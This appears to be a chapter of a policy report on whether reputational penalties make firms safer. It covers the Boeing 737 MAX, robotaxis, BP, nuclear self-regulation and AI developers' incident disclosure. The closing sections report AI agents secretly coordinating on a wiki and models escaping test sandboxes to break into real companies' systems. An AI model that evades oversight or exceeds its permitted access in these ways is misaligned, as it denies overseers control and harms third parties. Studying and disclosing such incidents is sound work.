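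NHTSA has so far treated Tesla's robotaxis much as it treated Autopilot, asking questions while the cars keep running. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that in October 2026 the agency was reviewing a petition over claims that the robotaxis speed in active school zones. The agency said about 1,000 cars were affected. The review is only a step towards deciding whether to investigate.

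A remote operator may take some of the blame for a robotaxi crash, but that person works on Tesla's behalf. If demand for Autopilot held up because there was a driver to blame, Tesla should lose more business after a serious robotaxi crash than after a similar crash in a customer's own car.

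## The Boeing 737 MAX: passengers, airlines and investors

Airline passengers rarely choose their aircraft, unlike Tesla's customers, who choose their own cars. Boeing sells to airlines, so travellers who distrust it can hurt it only indirectly, by avoiding its aircraft until airlines buy fewer or demand lower prices. After two 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, passengers, airlines and investors all had reason to penalise Boeing, but they responded very differently.

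### How one faulty sensor could bring down an aircraft

Boeing began developing the MAX in 2011 to compete with the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of Airbus's short-haul jet. As *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) explains, modifying the existing 737 was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. It also let Boeing certify the MAX as a variant of the older model, which spared airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators.

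The MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward and higher on the wing, made the nose tend to rise in some conditions. If the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, becomes too steep, the wings stop producing enough lift. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowered the nose when a sensor indicated a steep angle. It did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail, without a command from the pilots.

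The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. A single faulty sensor could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly in normal flight.

The fullest official account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew in Indonesia had to counter MCAS after a mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor that gave false readings. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit told them to use two switches that cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but not the use of the switches. The next day, another crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea after 13 minutes, killing all 189 people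 on board.

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX with no known technical problems took off from Addis Ababa. Its left sensor began giving false readings, MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board.

*Capacity Disruptions and Pricing* (Divakaruni and Navarro, 2025) notes that Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' handbook. Indonesia's investigators found that the Lion Air pilots had never learned how to respond quickly when the system malfunctioned, according to the Associated Press' *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react within three seconds, in line with guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that the crew took longer.

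The committee's Democratic staff conducted the House inquiry, and Republican members called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the Indonesian investigators, who had no stake in American politics, also criticised the reliance on one sensor. They did not put all the blame on Boeing, and their nine contributing factors included gaps in the maintenance log, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*.

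Boeing at first defended the design and suggested that the pilots were more to blame. Tesla makes a similar argument about drivers who use Autopilot, but those drivers know they have switched it on. The Lion Air pilots were supposed to correct a system that Boeing had not told them existed.

The FAA let the MAX keep flying after the Lion Air crash. Regulators around the world grounded it within days of a second crash. The United States was among the last to act, grounding the plane on 13 March 2019 for 20 months.

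### What passengers said and what they booked

MPR News' *737 Max scandal cuts Boeing's once rock-solid image* describes a 2019 survey of about 2,000 air travellers in which more than 80% said they would avoid the MAX during its first six months back in service. More than half said they would pay a higher fare to avoid it.

Passengers can only avoid an aircraft they recognise. Around the time the MAX returned, a Reuters/Ipsos survey found that only four in ten Americans remembered the crashes, according to FlyerTalk's *Are Flyers Forgetting the 737 MAX's Troubled History?* After being reminded of them, 57% said they would avoid the aircraft. Just 3% considered the aircraft model important. AirInsight reported that several airlines had stopped using the name MAX, which made the aircraft harder to identify. The Polish airline Enter Air referred to the two it ordered as 737-8s.

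The best evidence on actual bookings is Zhang's (2020) master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *A Statistical Analysis of the Potential Impact of Boeing 737 MAX Crashes*. Zhang looked at flights that airlines planned to switch to the MAX once the grounding ended. American Airlines planned to use the MAX for five of its 12 daily flights from Miami to New York's LaGuardia airport from 18 August 2020, and Air Canada for two of its 12 daily flights from Calgary to Toronto from 8 September. Zhang counted the occupied seats on the airlines' online seat maps for dates before and after each planned switch.

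| Affected flights | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| American: occupied seats per flight | 29.6 | 29.0 |
| American: share of the route's occupied seats | 51.4% | 50.1% |
| Air Canada: occupied seats per flight | 5.4 | 8.7 |
| Air Canada: share of the route's occupied seats | 15% | 21% |

Zhang found no statistically significant avoidance on either route, though the American figures contain weak evidence of it. After allowing for price, weekday and departure time, Zhang estimated that each MAX flight had 1.7 fewer occupied seats than other flights, about 6% of the average. If passengers were indifferent to the MAX, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with both no avoidance and enough avoidance to worry an airline.

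The data also cover only two routes, and only people who booked months ahead and had already chosen a seat, which American's cheapest tickets did not allow. Zhang collected the Air Canada figures in April 2020, when the pandemic had left many flights with no bookings. These MAX flights never took place as planned, because the grounding lasted past both dates.

When the MAX returned to service, passengers boarded it. The Brazilian airline Gol began flying it again on 9 December 2020 and filled 81% of its seats that month, one percentage point less than a year earlier, according to The Independent. But Gol was offering about a third fewer flights, and the 81% includes its older 737s. American resumed MAX flights on 29 December and let passengers change to a different aircraft free of charge. Thirteen of its first 14 MAX flights were more than 90% full, but that was a holiday week.

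Lost trust in the MAX can reduce fares without leaving seats empty. An article published by INFORMS (2020), an association of operations researchers, explains that if people avoid MAX flights, airlines' pricing software will lower fares until the seats fill. If an airline sold 150 seats at $200 before a crash and 150 at $190 afterwards, the aircraft would be just as full, but the flight would earn $1,500 less. No published study appears to have compared fares or bookings on MAX and other flights after the MAX returned to service, so nobody knows whether airlines had to offer such discounts.

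Earlier crashes suggest that any avoidance would have been brief. Zhang describes two studies of the DC-10, an airliner with several fatal crashes. One found no significant change in the market shares of airlines that flew it six to nine months after a 1979 crash that killed 273 people. The other found that bookings on DC-10 flights dropped substantially after a 1989 crash but recovered within six months. Zotova's *Post-crash airline pricing* (2017) similarly found that Alaska Airlines' fares fell relative to its competitors' only in the months right after its Flight 261 crashed.

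The MAX stayed grounded longer than any of these reactions lasted. Many passengers might have refused to board it in spring 2019 and changed their minds before it flew again.

### Why so few airlines switched to Airbus

Little more than a week after the second crash, Garuda Indonesia announced it was cancelling orders for 49 MAX jets worth about $5bn. According to Global Finance's *Boeing Crashes Its Growth Model*, the airline said prospective passengers were asking about the aircraft. Passengers' distrust would be expected to affect a manufacturer in this way, through airlines' orders, but an airline that wanted fewer aircraft for other reasons could have given the same explanation.

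Airlines had ordered nearly 4,400 MAX jets by the end of 2017. Divakaruni and Navarro cite an estimate that customers cancelled 1,200 orders, but not all of these cancellations reflected distrust of Boeing. The pandemic reduced airlines' need for aircraft from any manufacturer. The grounding also let airlines cancel without penalty, because purchase contracts commonly allow this once delivery is a year late.

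Deliveries shifted sharply towards Airbus. These are the totals the two manufacturers reported for all their commercial aircraft.

| Year | Boeing | Airbus | Airbus's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 806 | 800 | 50% |
| 2019 | 380 | 863 | 69% |
| 2020 | 157 | 566 | 78% |
| 2023 | 528 | 735 | 58% |
| 2024 | 348 | 766 | 69% |
| 2025 | 600 | 793 | 57% |

These shares mostly reflect how many aircraft Boeing could deliver. It couldn't deliver the MAX during the grounding, and a seven-week strike held back production in 2024. New orders are a better guide to what airlines wanted. Ryanair ordered 75 more MAX jets in December 2020, Southwest ordered another 100 in March 2021, and United ordered 200 that June. In 2025 Boeing won more orders than Airbus, net of cancellations, for the first time since 2018.

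Airlines that distrusted Boeing had few alternatives. Only Airbus made comparable aircraft in large numbers, and its customers had already booked years of production. By the end of 2025, Airbus had more than 8,000 aircraft on order, which would take over ten years to build at that year's pace. An airline that cancelled a MAX order would have had to join the back of that queue or lease whatever aircraft it could find.

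Changing manufacturer also means retraining pilots and mechanics, and buying different simulators and spare parts. Suppose, with invented figures, that an airline values a Boeing at $3m less than before because it trusts the company less, but switching to Airbus would cost $5m per aircraft. The airline would stay with Boeing, but might use its distrust to negotiate a discount of up to $3m per aircraft. Boeing can therefore keep the order but earn less from it. Manufacturers keep their prices confidential, so this reputational penalty is very hard to measure.

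Southwest was the airline hurt most by the grounding of the MAX, and because it flew only 737s, it was also among those least able to leave Boeing. It had operated two-thirds of all MAX flights by US carriers and had only older 737s to replace them. Divakaruni and Navarro estimate that its fares on affected routes rose by 1.7%, or about $4, which was five times the increase in its operating costs. Because it was short of aircraft, it could charge more for the seats it had left. American and United had other types of aircraft to spare, and their fares rose only in line with their costs.

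Pilots don't buy aircraft, but they can refuse to fly one they consider unsafe, so airlines needed their confidence before the MAX could return. Dennis Tajer, a spokesman for the pilots' union at American Airlines, told MPR News that trust in Boeing had gone from "trust but verify" to "show me".

### Counting the cost of lost trust

Boeing estimated in 2020 that the crisis had already cost it about $18.4bn, according to *Software is infrastructure* (2025). That included compensation to airlines, halted production, legal settlements, and repairing and recertifying the aircraft. Divakaruni and Navarro cite another estimate of $21bn in fines, compensation and legal fees. Almost none of the money in either estimate counts towards the reputational penalty.

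The same source put the indirect loss from the 1,200 cancelled orders at up to $60bn. That is $50m per aircraft, which looks more like the price of a MAX than the profit on one. If we assume a 15% profit margin for illustration, the cancellations cost Boeing $9bn, some of it due to the pandemic. On these assumptions, lost trust cost Boeing less than half as much as the direct costs did. In the British cases that Armour and colleagues studied, lost trust cost firms several times more than fines and compensation. The comparison is rough, because the $9bn leaves out discounts and orders that airlines never placed.

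Investors also marked down companies that depended on the MAX. *The effects of negative reputational contagion on international airlines* (Collings, Corbet and colleagues, 2022) found that falls in Boeing's share price spread to airlines with large MAX orders, particularly low-cost carriers, and to leasing companies. The response was clearest after the second crash, and analysts seem to have been slow to see what the first one meant for the wider industry. *Guilt through association* (2020) found that hostile social-media posts affected the share prices of airlines with all-Boeing fleets.

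Both studies describe the fall in the airlines' value as damage to their reputations, but neither shows how much of it came from lost trust. An airline that had counted on a fuel-efficient aircraft and could not fly it would have lost value even if its passengers' trust had not changed.

### Two studies of Boeing's bad year

On 5 January 2024, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused emergency exit) blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as the plane climbed above 16,000 feet. Nobody died. The FAA grounded the MAX 9 for three weeks, and Alaska and United cancelled thousands of flights, according to Skift's *Boeing 737 Max 9 Is Back in Service*.

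Manthey, Beyer and colleagues (2025), in *The “Blowout Effect”*, measured share prices over the next five trading days and estimated that 19 aviation firms together lost $27bn. Boeing fell 14.9% more than the wider market, a loss of about $23bn based on its value at the end of 2023, while Airbus gained 5.2%. All nine airlines in the sample fell, by 7.2% on average, and Manthey and colleagues suggest that investors blamed them for choosing a careless supplier.

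That explanation is doubtful, because JetBlue, Frontier, Spirit and Allegiant flew no Boeing aircraft at the time. On the last of the five days, Delta cut its profit forecast and its shares fell sharply, which pulled down other airlines' shares. The study also subtracted the market's return from each firm's without allowing for airline shares' tendency to swing more than the market. The $27bn is therefore a poor estimate of the damage from the blowout, although the large fall in Boeing's shares is convincing.

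In *Stock Market Reaction to the Recurring Incidents at Boeing*, Cró, Moutinho and Martins (2025) examined eight events from the first half of 2024, including the blowout. Seven were nonfatal incidents on Boeing aircraft, and the eighth was an official report on problems with the MAX.

| Group | Average abnormal return over three days |
|---|---|
| Boeing | −3.69% |
| Airbus | +2.11% |
| Embraer | +2.50% |
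| Airlines with more Boeings than the median | −1.47% |
| Airlines with fewer Boeings than the median | +1.15% |
| Low-cost airlines | −1.12% |
| Airlines with below-median safety records | −1.91% |

The study found no significant effect across its 55 airlines as a group. Investors apparently expected Boeing's trouble to benefit its rivals and hurt the airlines that relied on it. They treated the problem as Boeing's own, whereas toy buyers in 2007 also turned away from companies that had recalled nothing. Airlines that relied on Boeing may have lost value because they expected late aircraft as well as nervous passengers. After the incidents, Ryanair had to postpone delivery of 30% of the aircraft it had on order.

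The averages probably exaggerate the effect of a typical incident. Four of the eight events took place between 1 and 11 March, so the study counted some of the same price movements more than once. News of a criminal investigation into the blowout also broke during those days. Some of the incidents may have had more to do with an airline's maintenance than with Boeing's factories. Krieger and Chen, whom Cró and colleagues cite, found that manufacturers' shares kept falling for weeks after a crash that might be their fault but recovered when the manufacturer was not at fault.

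### Did the losses make Boeing careful?

The crisis of 2019 gave Boeing an unusually strong financial reason to improve quality. Yet in October 2023 it delivered the Alaska aircraft without the four bolts that secure the door plug. Manthey and colleagues attribute the missing bolts to Boeing's supplier Spirit AeroSystems, but the NTSB concluded in June 2025 that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug for a repair and left the bolts out. It blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight.

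Cró and colleagues report that an FAA audit of MAX production after the blowout found failures in 33 of 89 tests and 97 alleged cases of non-compliance, so the problem went beyond one aircraft. The losses after 2019 did not prevent serious failures in quality control. They may have prevented others, since nobody can observe how Boeing would have behaved without them. Boeing did correct the fault behind the crashes. MCAS now compares both sensors and no longer pushes the nose down repeatedly.

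Boeing had to fix MCAS before the 737 MAX could fly again, and regulators checked the work. A missing bolt behind a cabin wall is much easier to overlook, and rushing production saves money immediately. Boeing also knew from experience that most airlines could not switch to another manufacturer. The losses may even have made it harder for Boeing to improve. The company borrowed heavily to survive the grounding and the pandemic, and many experienced workers left. Cró and colleagues cite research by Kini and others that found heavily indebted firms tend to invest less in quality and recall more products.

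Before 2024, the FAA had put only weak pressure on Boeing. The House Committee found that in November 2018 the agency began a formal action over "undue pressure" on Boeing employees who did safety work on the FAA's behalf. Boeing asked for three extensions before replying, and the FAA rejected the reply. FAA managers had also approved the MAX's rudder cable design against the recommendation of at least 18 FAA officials.

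After the blowout, the FAA capped MAX production at 38 jets a month. It raised the cap to 42 in October 2025, after reviewing Boeing's production lines. The cap is a more direct incentive than the threat of losing customers, because Boeing can sell more aircraft only by satisfying inspectors that it builds them properly. The cap works even when airlines have no alternative. Its effect is hard to isolate, though, because Boeing's problems and the strike kept production below 38 a month for much of 2024.

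The criminal case had less effect. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA about MCAS, but agreed to drop the charge if the company complied with the terms of an agreement for three years. Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5bn: $1.77bn in compensation to airlines, $500m for victims' families and a $243.6m fine. The fine was little more than 1% of the estimated $21bn in direct costs. Prosecutors charged only one individual, a former Boeing pilot, and a jury acquitted him.

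The door plug blew out two days before Boeing's three-year agreement with prosecutors ended. Prosecutors decided Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to detect fraud, and in July 2024 the company agreed to plead guilty. A federal judge rejected that deal in December. In May 2025 the Justice Department agreed not to prosecute, in return for about $1.1bn in fines, further compensation for families and spending on safety and compliance. The judge criticised the new agreement but dismissed the case in November 2025, so Boeing avoided a criminal conviction over the crashes.

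Boeing began 2026 with more than 6,000 aircraft on order. It delivered 600 in 2025, its most since 2018, and made its first annual profit since then, though only because it had sold part of its software business. In January 2026, two years after the blowout, Alaska Airlines placed the largest order in its history, including 105 MAX 10s. Alaska may have regained its trust in Boeing, but its main fleet was almost entirely 737s, so it also had much to lose by switching.

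## Whether punished firms become safer

Boeing lost billions of dollars after the 737 MAX crashes and still delivered an aircraft with four bolts missing. A large fall in a firm's value shows that customers or investors punished it, but whether its products then become safer depends on how its managers respond.

If a robotaxi hits a cyclist and the company fears losing riders, it could buy better sensors, publicize a donation to a cycling charity, or stop recording near misses so that later problems don't reach the news. Any of these might keep riders loyal, but only better sensors would protect cyclists.

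### Learning from recalls

Carmakers recall cars often enough for researchers to follow the same firms through many failures. In *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, Haunschild and Rhee (2004) used every recall by carmakers that sold passenger cars in the United States between 1966 and 1999 to study whether a carmaker learns more from voluntary recalls or forced ones. Outside pressure might prompt a complacent firm to investigate thoroughly. It might also make managers defensive, so that they do only what the order requires.

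Voluntary recalls reduced a carmaker's later involuntary recalls more than involuntary ones did. Haunschild and Rhee attribute this at least partly to carmakers learning less deeply from involuntary recalls. The effect also differed between specialist carmakers and those with a broad range of products.

This finding is discouraging if punishment is meant to teach firms to be careful, but it has other possible explanations. Carmakers that recall voluntarily may have been better at fixing problems to begin with. A carmaker that routinely recalls cars before the regulator acts will also face fewer forced recalls, even if its cars have as many faults as before. And some recalls are hard to classify as voluntary or forced, such as Tesla's 2023 Autopilot recall, which the company made without accepting NHTSA's analysis.

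Bad publicity seems to influence voluntary recalls. Astvansh, Wang and Wei (2022), in *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls*, found that news coverage affected voluntary recalls for severe faults, but not forced recalls or recalls for minor faults. They conclude that the media can improve public safety this way. Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024), in a review of recall research, are less sure how managers react to a threat such as an activist campaign about unsafe products. Some managers may recall more, while others may hold back because a recall makes them look incompetent and could hurt their job prospects.

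### Accidents and profit targets

A reputational penalty also changes a firm's finances, which can affect safety whatever the managers intend. Peter Madsen, a management researcher at Brigham Young University, studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. BYU reports that accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were very close to its target. An accident was 7% less likely for every 10% that profits deviated from the target in either direction. Madsen attributes this to people taking risks to reach a goal, often without realising it.

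By that estimate, an airline 20% above its target is roughly 14% less likely to have an accident than one exactly on it. If a scandal wiped out the surplus, the airline's risk would rise by about 16%. The same scandal would push an airline that started on target well below it, making that airline safer. So a penalty of a given size could raise or lower accident risk, depending on where the airline started relative to its target.

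Madsen's 915 accidents ranged from fatal crashes to a baggage cart hitting a parked plane, but the pattern held when he used 5,829 less serious incidents instead. The evidence is less settled for airlines far below target. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) linked weaker finances to more accidents, at least among smaller airlines. Madsen thinks earlier studies disagreed because they looked for a straight-line relationship. INSEAD Knowledge's *How airlines manage conflicts between profits and safety* describes research in which managers became more cautious when profits fell short, but also acknowledges that safety records worsen when margins are low.

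### BP's falling injury rate

Firms under pressure may improve the kind of safety that people measure. The oil company BP reported in 2009 that injuries and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999. *Changing Business as Usual*, by the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill (2011), contrasts that figure with BP's major accidents.

In 2000 BP's Grangemouth complex in Scotland had three potentially deadly accidents within two weeks. BP's chief executive told staff that the company would learn from them. In 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. A year later its pipelines in Alaska leaked over 200,000 gallons of oil. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 men.

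Investigators of the Texas City refinery explosion found that BP's managers had measured and rewarded personal safety, which means avoiding injuries such as slips and sprains. The managers had paid much less attention to process safety, which covers hazards such as corroded pipes and obsolete equipment. Sprains at a refinery can decline every year while an explosion becomes more likely. A robotaxi company could make a similar mistake by focusing on minor collisions because they dominate its crash statistics.

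Exxon, by contrast, introduced a company-wide safety system after the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spilled more than a quarter of a million barrels of oil in 1989. By its own count, its vessels had no spills between 2006 and 2009. Exxon had also paid about $2.1bn to clean up the spill, and Congress had passed a stricter law on oil pollution in 1990, so damage to its reputation was only one of several reasons to change. BP's fines for its earlier accidents were much smaller, at $290,000 for a ruptured gas line in the North Sea and just over $20m, including restitution, for the Alaskan leak.

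### Repairing the image

In a 2012 survey, Karpoff listed how firms rebuild damaged reputations as an open question. Akey, Lewellen and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *Hacking corporate reputations*, using data breaches and 2,700 other damaging events. Data breaches are useful because they rarely change the quality of what a firm sells; for example, the theft of employee records from a soft-drinks company doesn't affect its drinks.

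Share prices fell 1–1.5% around both kinds of event. The working-paper version, *Hacking Corporate Reputations* (2024), gives more detail on how the affected firms then behaved compared with firms that had no such event.

| Response | After a data breach | After another damaging event |
|---|---|---|
| Charitable giving, per year for four years | $0.70m–$1.49m more | $0.98m–$1.85m more |
| Political contributions, per election cycle | $100,000–$250,000 more | $100,000–$250,000 more |
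| Wages, per employee per year | $600–$1,200 more | No increase |
| IT security | More investment | No increase |
| Advertising | No increase | No increase |

Only the spending on IT security is preventive. The evidence for this spending includes a 12-percentage-point rise in the share of firms that discussed IT security in their annual reports. A firm can write about security without improving it, so a fall in later breaches would be stronger evidence of improvement.

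The charitable giving cost far less than the damage. A 1% fall in share price costs the shareholders of a $10bn firm $100m, while even the largest estimate for donations is $7.4m over four years. Higher wages can cost much more than donations, at $6m–$12m a year for a firm with 10,000 employees.

Firms directed this money at the people whose goodwill they needed. They raised wages only when a breach had exposed employees' records. Consumer businesses did the most to improve their social responsibility scores. Major government contractors increased their political contributions more than other firms, and contributions rose most sharply after regulatory violations. A robotaxi company that behaved the same way would try to win over its riders and the officials who issue its permits. It would have little reason to win back pedestrians unless riders or officials cared about them.

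### Reasons to keep quiet

A firm that discovers a dangerous fault can often choose whether to tell anyone. If it discloses the fault, it suffers the penalty now and for certain. If it says nothing, the fault may never come out. Ignoring conscience and the harm to other people, keeping quiet pays when

p × L < D

A firm gains by hiding a fault if disclosing it now would cost more than the loss from being found out later, multiplied by the chance of being found out. Suppose disclosure would cost $50m and being found out would cost $200m, including any extra punishment for hiding the fault. The firm then gains by keeping quiet if the chance of discovery is below 25%.

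A harsher public reaction gives a firm more reason to prevent failures, but also more reason to hide those that occur. Suppose the chance of discovery is 10%, and hiding a failure saves the firm $30m on average compared with disclosing it. If customers became twice as unforgiving, doubling both the cost of disclosure and the cost of being caught, hiding it would save $60m. The cost of being caught can be large. Cruise lost its permits partly because it had not told officials that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

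Employees face a similar choice about whether to report safety problems. Investigators found that BP's Texas City refinery did not encourage people to report bad news. In a survey of the Deepwater Horizon crew a few weeks before the explosion, 46% felt that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. If employees don't report a fault, managers may not learn of it in time to prevent an accident.

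Hidden failures also distort the evidence about safety. A firm that reports fewer incidents after a scandal may have become more careful or may only be disclosing less, and outsiders can't tell which from the count alone.

Several researchers argue that developers of general AI systems have a reason to keep incidents to themselves. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) says that developers hold the records needed to diagnose failures but have "poor incentives" to share some of what they find. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a survey of how developers handle reports of flaws, found little evidence that they publish the reports or pass them to competitors, even when a competitor's model could plausibly have the same weakness. A carmaker would do similar harm by hiding a fault in a part its competitors also used.

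In one example from 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had used a German wiki to coordinate with one another while carrying out tasks on their own. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stayed quiet about this for weeks. According to *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it spoke up only after outside researchers had published the story. Mowshowitz argues that developers should no longer be free to decide whether to disclose such events. The delay fits the argument about incentives, but OpenAI may also have thought the matter minor. Mowshowitz accepts that later incidents also revealed all the abilities the agents showed.

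On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of models behaving in ways it had not intended. Fried and Sabin (2026) write in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company will report straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases take longer, and legal or security obligations can delay the details. Employees can appeal to senior leaders if a colleague overrules them. This makes it harder for OpenAI to stay silent about incidents, but it still decides which cases qualify, and no outsider enforces the deadlines. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the EU code OpenAI signed also has reporting deadlines, but they did not cover this kind of event.

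### Making disclosure cheaper or compulsory

Confidential reporting lowers D, what a firm loses by admitting a failure. European aviation already relies partly on this kind of reporting. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) describes EU rules that combine compulsory and voluntary reports, remove identifying details and avoid punishing people for what they report. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a government database of AI incidents with simple, anonymous reporting, which would also send useful findings back to the industry.

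Compulsory reporting adds legal penalties to L, on the other side of the inequality. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends requiring reports from developers and inviting them from users, with confidentiality where a report contains trade secrets. User reports make it more likely that a failure will come out even if the developer omits it. Cruise's first federal reports were incomplete despite a legal duty to report.

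If only the regulator sees a report, customers can't use it to choose a safer company. The reputational penalty disappears, and the regulator itself has to pressure companies to improve. Reports are also hard to anonymize when there are few firms. *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that an unusual combination of details can identify an incident even without a name, and the public could probably guess which of two or three robotaxi companies had reported a crash in a particular city.

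### What lawsuits reveal

The legal scholar Roy Shapira thinks that courts and regulators can make reputational penalties more accurate. In *Reputation Through Litigation* (2016), he argues that the market punishes some firms too much and others too little because customers know little about what happened and give too much weight to the most vivid details. The media emphasise what attracts an audience, and companies add to the confusion by blaming scapegoats.

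A lawsuit or official investigation provides what Shapira calls a second opinion of a firm's failure. It can reveal what senior managers knew, when they knew it, and whether the failure was an isolated mistake or typical of how the firm operates. His standard example is internal emails that a company has to hand over during a case. Customers can use this information to reconsider their first reaction, even if the court never orders the firm to pay anything.

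Polinsky and Shavell proposed abolishing product liability for widely sold products, partly because manufacturers are already careful for fear of damaging their reputations. Shapira replies that this fear works as well as it does because lawsuits supply the facts. Without lawsuits, customers would find it harder to tell careless firms from unlucky ones. In a shorter piece on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Reputation Through Litigation*, he criticises settlements in which a company neither admits nor denies the allegations, because they end a case before the public learns much.

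The NTSB's report on Uber contained this kind of information, but it was published long after people first reacted to the crash. Shapira also recognises that companies can distort the information that comes out in court, and that a judge's criticism sometimes helps the defendant. His argument rests on theory, examples and interviews, so it is stronger on how litigation could improve reputational judgments than on how often it does.

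Fear of lawsuits can also reduce the evidence available to courts. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that after cyberattacks, firms and their insurers sometimes turn to lawyers rather than engineers, and suppress the technical findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This is compatible with Shapira, because a court can still expose records that exist, but a firm expecting to be sued may keep fewer of them. Requiring firms to investigate and report serious failures would help with both problems.

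### How nuclear operators policed each other

American nuclear operators found a way to share bad news with each other without telling their customers. In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its members' plants. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the main study of the institute, describes operators who had come to see unsafe utilities as a threat to them all.

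An accident at one nuclear plant could damage the other operators' reputations and also leave them with a bill. The commentator Devanney stresses that under a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, the plants were in effect each other's insurers.

The commission on Deepwater Horizon studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for the oil industry, and described how it worked in 2010. Teams of about 20 people inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Some were permanent staff and others were on loan from utilities, but nobody inspected their own employer. An inspection took five or six weeks, including two on site. INPO then shared useful lessons with the whole industry, without naming the plant.

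Once a year INPO's president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and read out a grade for every site, from 1 (the best) to 5. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 would trigger a shutdown, although no site had received that grade since the late 1980s. Utilities paid less to insure plants with better grades, and the industry's own insurer effectively required membership in INPO.

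This arrangement overcame much of the free-riding that Winfree and McCluskey describe among firms with a shared reputation. INPO's inspectors could tell careful operators from careless ones, which customers could not do, and the other chief executives had good reason to care about the difference.

INPO's chief executive told the commission that a typical reactor had gone from seven automatic shutdowns a year in the 1980s to none, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Workers' routine exposure to radiation had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level, and reactors produced 91% of their maximum output, up from 63%. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but there are no American plants without it to compare against. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was also inspecting the plants, and operators earned more when their reactors ran without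 interruption. The Union of Concerned Scientists has criticised INPO for inspecting some plants too gently and questioned whether an organisation that depends on the industry's money can be impartial.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO relied on the regulator. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems, including employees asleep on the job. INPO scheduled more inspections and sent letters expressing growing concern, but the response from the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not satisfy it. The plant closed only when the NRC, prompted by INPO's concerns, ordered a shutdown. When the company submitted a plan to restart the plant, a panel of industry experts condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

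Self-policing has gone badly without a regulator to enforce it. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. It abandoned the programme in 2008, after banks such as Bear Stearns misjudged their exposure to the housing market. Electricity companies persuaded the government to rely on their voluntary plan for storing toxic coal ash. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

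Nuclear operators also had unusual advantages. They ran a limited number of fixed sites with similar designs, so an engineer from one plant could judge another. The commission expected oil companies to find it harder to judge each other, because they use more varied technology and worry about revealing secrets to competitors or breaking antitrust law. Robotaxi companies have the same difficulties. Their software is their main commercial secret, and they compete for the same passengers, whereas most American utilities in 1979 sold electricity in their own territories. Waymo's rides grew rapidly after Cruise lost its permits, so a robotaxi company may expect to gain more from a rival's failure than from helping to prevent it.

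## Whether reputation disciplines AI developers

General AI systems can write, program and operate other software, and businesses increasingly buy them to do work unsupervised. Between July and September 2026, four major developers disclosed or confirmed that their models had broken into real organisations' computers during security tests. The developers' customers were free to leave, but the available figures show no large-scale departure. These figures are too coarse to rule out a smaller loss of business.

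### Four similar failures in two months

Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, reports that two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and found similar cases, and Meta and Google followed. In each case, testers were measuring how well a model could hack practice targets on networks that should have had no internet connection.

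| Developer | When the public learned | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2026 | OpenAI disclosed it |
| Anthropic | 30 July | Anthropic disclosed three incidents |
| Meta | 5 August | Meta confirmed a press report |
| Anthropic | September | Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January |
| Google | 18 September | Google confirmed a press report of three incidents in May |

According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), OpenAI's agent reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, while configuration errors had left internet access open in Anthropic's and Meta's tests. An outside contractor, Irregular, ran the tests involving Anthropic, Meta and Google.

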